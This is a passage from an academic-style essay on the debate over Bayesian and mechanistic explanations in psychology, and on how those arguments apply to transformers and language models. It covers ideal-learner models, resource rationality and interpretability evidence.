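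In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) suggest that the real students may have reasoned like this. They cite a model by Mozer and colleagues that used only two memories for each prediction but fitted the students' answers as well as the Bayesian model did. In later experiments by Lewandowsky and colleagues, the Bayesian model did better than the two-memory model, but that does not rule out other shortcuts.

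### The charge of telling just-so stories

Jones and Love had started the dispute a year earlier with *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They objected to research that tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without describing psychological or neural processes. They compared it to behaviourism, which also ignored what happens inside the head. Anderson had written in 1990 that a rational theory "focuses us on what is outside the head rather than what is inside". Jones and Love also complained that theorists seldom compared Bayesian models with different assumptions, so an untested set of assumptions might fit the data just as well.

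Bowers and Davis built a broader case on these premises:

- Modellers can choose the prior, the likelihood and the goal, and they often do so after seeing the data.
- A merely good solution to a problem produces much the same behaviour as the best one, so a close match with the best one is weak evidence for it.
- Biology and the brain's ways of processing information also shape behaviour, sometimes without serving any purpose, and a theory of ideal behaviour leaves this out.

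Bowers and Davis conclude that many Bayesian theories are "just so" stories that could make almost any behaviour look optimal. For example, Weiss and colleagues explained why objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast by proposing a prior that most things move slowly, which has more influence when the visual evidence is poor, but they had not measured how fast things move. Other researchers then found that fast objects can seem even faster at low contrast, and defenders of the theory replied that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit this too.

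The objective a model assumes can be just as flexible. Goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going, but most jump early. One analysis called jumping early optimal, assuming that goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal if they stood still. If goalkeepers had waited, a theorist could have called that optimal too, because it saves more penalties. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that Bayesian theorists can be selective about which tasks they study and which models they report.

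Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011) that nobody holds the view Jones and Love attacked, because Bayesian researchers do study algorithms and compare models. Holyoak and Lu cited research on causal learning as an example in *What the Bayesian framework has contributed to understanding cognition* (2011). Comparing several Bayesian models in that field had resolved old controversies and led to better models of the underlying algorithm.

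### What an ideal solution can explain

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply to Bowers and Davis by distinguishing a model from a framework. A model makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, and an experiment can refute it. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and researchers should judge it by whether it keeps producing useful ones. They also argue that rival models have as much freedom, but that freedom is less visible. Many neural network models of reading, for instance, use the logarithm of a word's frequency because it fits the data.

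Griffiths and colleagues mainly argue that an ideal solution gives a teleological explanation, one that explains behaviour by its function. In their thought experiment, scientists have identified every mechanism behind human behaviour, but we can still ask why people have these mechanisms and not others, and whether a simple principle unites them. Similarly, a theory of aerodynamics explains the shape of a wing without describing bones and muscles. They expect a correct mechanistic model to fit behaviour better than a correct functional one, because it also captures how the mechanism falls short of the ideal. Comparing fit is therefore a poor way to choose between the two kinds of explanation.

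Bowers and Davis replied in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012) that a functional explanation is no better supported than its assumptions, and that a different prior would often explain the same data. They would accept that a Bayesian model contributes something if it made a new prediction that existing models miss, but found few such cases.

A functional explanation also needs a causal link. According to Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, a theorist has to establish that a system behaves in a certain way, that this behaviour is optimal, and that the system behaves this way because doing so is optimal. Natural selection can provide this link in biology. Gradient descent can provide it in a neural network, but only for behaviour that lowers the training loss.

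In the ideal-learner model of Wurgaft and colleagues, training can explain why a transformer's predictions approach those of a Bayesian learner, because a transformer that makes better use of its context has a lower loss. Experiments by Raventós and colleagues support this explanation, since their transformers learned a different predictor when the training tasks came from a different distribution.

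The preference for the generalizing predictor G over the memorizing predictor M has no such link. M has the lower training loss, so gradient descent on that loss does not favour G for being simple. The model makes the choice of G rational by adding a prior that favours simplicity, but it doesn't explain how a network comes to have that prior. The prior could come from the architecture or the speed of learning. Either would then be the explanation, and the prior would be a compact description of its effect.

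### The case for starting from mechanism

McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues had already argued in *Letting structure emerge* (2010) that research should not start from an ideal solution. Their analogy is an ant nest, whose passages can form an elaborate network. The ants have no blueprint, so a researcher who began by looking for one would not find it. The ants only react to certain gases. When these build up, the ants carry grains of dirt outside, which lets the gases escape and also creates the passages.

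McClelland and colleagues think that the hypotheses and priors of Bayesian models may be useful as rough descriptions but absent from the process that produces the behaviour. They say the same of familiar units of language, such as syllables. The word "memory", as people pronounce it, has more than two syllables but fewer than three. If the categories in a theory are only approximations, it is a mistake to ask how the mind chooses between them.

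They support this with an experiment in which people learned how often events went together. When people had plenty of time to make explicit predictions, they could use information about causes and draw the correct inferences. When they had to respond very quickly, they seemed to learn by making small adjustments to associations. The statistics, and therefore the ideal solution, were the same in both cases, so the ideal solution could not explain the difference.

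Their longest example is about infants aged eight to ten months. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy at location A, and the infant finds it there. The experimenter then hides it at B in full view, but after a short delay the infant still reaches for A. The traditional explanation is that infants lack the hypothesis that objects exist independently of their own actions. McClelland and colleagues favour a model of how the brain plans a reach, in which the memory of earlier reaches competes with the sight of the toy at B.

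As this model predicted, experimenters could make the error appear or disappear by changing the delay, the number of earlier reaches, or how noticeable the covers were. Some infants reached back to A even when there was no toy, which is hard to explain by a belief about toys. A Bayesian could include avoiding the effort of changing a motor plan among the infant's goals, but would have had little reason to do so before seeing the results.

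McClelland and colleagues also object that separating the levels of explanation gives theorists an extra way to protect a theory. They can count results that fit the ideal as support and attribute the rest to an unspecified algorithm. The ideal-learner model is open to this objection where theorists attribute a network's failure to reach M to the way gradient descent works.

### Which charges apply to neural networks?

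Researchers know far more about an experimental network than about a person, although they don't have the same advantage with every language model.

| What a modeller needs to know | People | Small transformers in experiments | Commercial language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner experienced | Estimated from samples | Known exactly | Often known only to the developer |
| What the learner optimizes | Assumed or inferred from behaviour | A loss chosen by the experimenter | Several losses in successive stages, often unpublished |
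| How it works inside | Partly measurable | Every weight and activation is available | Available to outsiders only if the developer releases the weights |
| What happens if it learns again | Not testable | Cheap to test | Very expensive to test |

The objection that theorists can choose any prior is much weaker for small transformers. The experimenters create the tasks, which fixes the priors within M and G in advance, so theorists can't adjust them to fit the results, as the motion theorists proposed to do with theirs. The training loss is also known, whereas the goalkeeper's goal was a matter of opinion.

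Theorists still have some freedom in choosing the prior over strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues chose which strategies to include, fitted the prior's strength to the networks' behaviour and, for some experiments, corrected the complexity of G after seeing a mismatch. Theorists can also still be accused of selecting convenient tasks, because they can make an exact comparison only on tasks whose ideal solution they can calculate. When Turnbull and Simon used task sets with unusual statistics, the timing of memorization changed in a way that the model did not predict.

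Optimal behaviour is easier to tell from merely good behaviour in neural networks than in people, because experimenters can change a network's mechanism without changing the ideal solution. No psychologist can slow the learning of one connection in a child's brain and leave everything else alone. Gibson and colleagues did the equivalent in a transformer, and the number of tasks needed for generalization roughly doubled. Bowers and Davis's premise that processing details shape behaviour without serving a purpose was therefore correct in this case.

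### Optimal use of limited resources

Resource rationality is a compromise between the two kinds of explanation. It assumes that a mind makes near-optimal use of limited time, energy and memory, so the best strategy is the one that maximizes

value of the resulting decisions − cost of the computation

Griffiths and colleagues describe an application to a well-known human error. If one option is right 70% of the time and another 30%, people tend to choose the first about 70% of the time, although they would do better to always choose it. Vul and colleagues proposed that people sample a single outcome from their posterior distribution and act on it.

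This strategy is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the time. Imagining three outcomes and following the majority raises this to 61%. If a right decision is worth 1 and each imagined outcome subtracts 0.03, the net value is 0.55 for imagining one outcome and 0.52 for imagining three. Guessing without imagining any is worth 0.50, so imagining one is best. Experiments can test the theory's prediction that people will choose the better option more consistently when more is at stake.

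The proposed mechanism also changes what the Bayesian model describes. If each person acts on a single sample, the posterior describes the spread of answers in a group, and no individual needs to weigh all the alternatives. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2026) make the general point in *Considering psychological mechanisms can change the interpretation of Bayesian models*. It also applies to the ideal-learner model, where a weight of 0.5 on M could mean that every network is a mixture or that half of the networks memorize.

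Fleig-Goldstein defends claims of optimality as part of this method. In Anderson's original version, a researcher whose predictions fail revises the assumed goal or environment, and has no guidance if no revision works. In the resource-rational version, a failed prediction is a clue to an unknown limit of the system. The researcher adds that limit, derives new predictions and looks for the next mismatch. Fleig-Goldstein compares this to research on gravity, in which researchers used gaps between calculated and observed orbits to discover details that the calculations had left out.

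An added constraint needs independent confirmation, or it may only protect the theory from a failed prediction. Astronomers explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, and then found Neptune with a telescope. They explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed did not exist, and the fault was in Newton's theory.

### Is slow learning a constraint?

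Wurgaft and colleagues treat sublinear sample efficiency, the slow growth of evidence as γN^(1−α), as a computational limit.

The assumption can be tested, because a long series of measurements restricts the constants γ and α, and the networks might have behaved in a way that no choice of constants could fit. Suppose γ is 1 and α is 0.5 in one version of the model, while γ is 0.1 and α is 0.25 in another. After 10,000 steps, the evidence is equivalent to 100 examples in both versions, so a single measurement at that point could not distinguish them. After 160,000 steps, it is equivalent to 400 examples in the first version and 800 in the second.

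Still, a formula for how fast a network learns does not by itself explain why it learns at that speed. In the sampling example, a person saves effort by stopping early, and the theory derives the error from that saving. The ideal-learner formula contains no such trade-off. Each training step uses the same amount of computation, and the theory does not show that gradient descent makes the best use of it. Changing the schedule of step sizes can bring a network closer to the predicted path without additional steps. Sublinear efficiency is therefore better described as a property of the training procedure than as a limit within which the procedure is optimal.

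An experimenter could try to confirm it independently, as astronomers did with Neptune. The first step would be to train a network on an unlimited supply of tasks, where it has nothing to memorize, and estimate α from its loss curve. The experimenter could then use that value, without refitting it, to predict when a similar network trained on a limited set of tasks will switch from G to M. Success would show that α describes the learner and not just the curve it was fitted to.

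### Different mechanisms, similar behaviour

Even a constraint that passed this test would not reveal which algorithm a network uses. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4 for the probability of the same event. Its answers varied most for events of intermediate probability and least for those near 0 or 1. People's answers show the same pattern.

At least two mechanisms would produce this pattern. A system could imagine k cases and report how often the event occurs in them, which gives its answers a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the probability. Or it could calculate the log-odds of the event with noise of fixed standard deviation σ, which gives its answers a standard deviation of about σp(1 − p). Both expressions are largest at p = 0.5, but between p = 0.5 and p = 0.1 the first falls by 40% and the second by 64%. A careful experiment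 could therefore rule out one mechanism, but a third might still fit the results.

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this problem is worse for language models than for people. Decades of research have narrowed the range of algorithms that psychologists have to consider, and they understand the other influences on performance, such as attention, motivation and working memory. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about language models, whose answers can depend on the format of the prompt or on how the text is split into tokens.

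Interference from a prompt's format can greatly weaken the evidence from a failed test question. Suppose a model that can't do a certain kind of arithmetic fails a question 95% of the time, and a model that can do it fails only when the format interferes. If the format interferes 5% of the time, a failure is 19 times as likely from a model that can't do the arithmetic as from one that can. If it interferes half the time, a failure is only 1.9 times as likely. The talk concludes that evidence from inside a language model can distinguish between algorithms that its behaviour cannot distinguish.

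This conclusion is convincing for large models trained on text, but less so for transformers trained from scratch on urns or regression, where the experimenters control the format and know the data. Evidence from inside a network is also uncertain, because a belief that researchers can read from a model's activity may not affect its answers, as in the later layers of the flight-recommendation model.

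### Forecasts, interventions and warnings

A normative account is more useful than a mechanistic one when only its developer can inspect a model. Outsiders may still know roughly what the model's training objective was, and McCoy and colleagues used this knowledge to predict some unexpected errors. A model trained to predict text should favour answers that are common in text, even when a question has only one correct answer. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. It decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the sentence was probable and 13% of the time when it was improbable.

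GPT-4 is an old model, and these figures may not apply to newer ones, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact figures. Suppose 30 is four times as common in text as 29, and the evidence the model gets from the list favours 29 by three to one. The odds are then four to three in favour of 30, the wrong answer. If the model counted reliably, the evidence for 29 would be overwhelming and the prior would not matter. So the forecast depends on one fact about the mechanism, that the model counts unreliably, and the errors are in turn evidence for that fact.

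The mechanistic account is better at predicting what happens when someone changes a part of the network. Nanda and colleagues studied a network whose normative description is that it adds numbers modulo 113. An experimenter who damaged this network could not predict its errors from that description, but could from its circuit. If only the component with frequency 14 remained, answers that are off by 8 would score almost as high as the correct one, so errors of 8 should be the most common. When the training data changes, however, the normative account often gives the simpler prediction, because a new distribution of tasks implies a new ideal predictor.

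The two accounts can predict different kinds of failure on unfamiliar inputs. The normative account can predict failures that occur because a learner's prior excludes the truth. For example, anyone who knows the memorizing predictor's training tasks can say in advance which new tasks it will get wrong. The transformer in the relabelling test from *Learning Source Structure* failed in this way.

Other failures come from the procedure a network has learned. For example, Dalal and colleagues' transformer did badly when it had to combine a key to the symbols with arithmetic. A normative model doesn't predict this failure, because the context contained the information needed for the right answer. A researcher would have to know how the network combines the two steps to foresee it. This is feasible for a small network whose whole algorithm someone has traced. In a large model, a researcher who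 understands one circuit can't assume that an unfamiliar input will use it.
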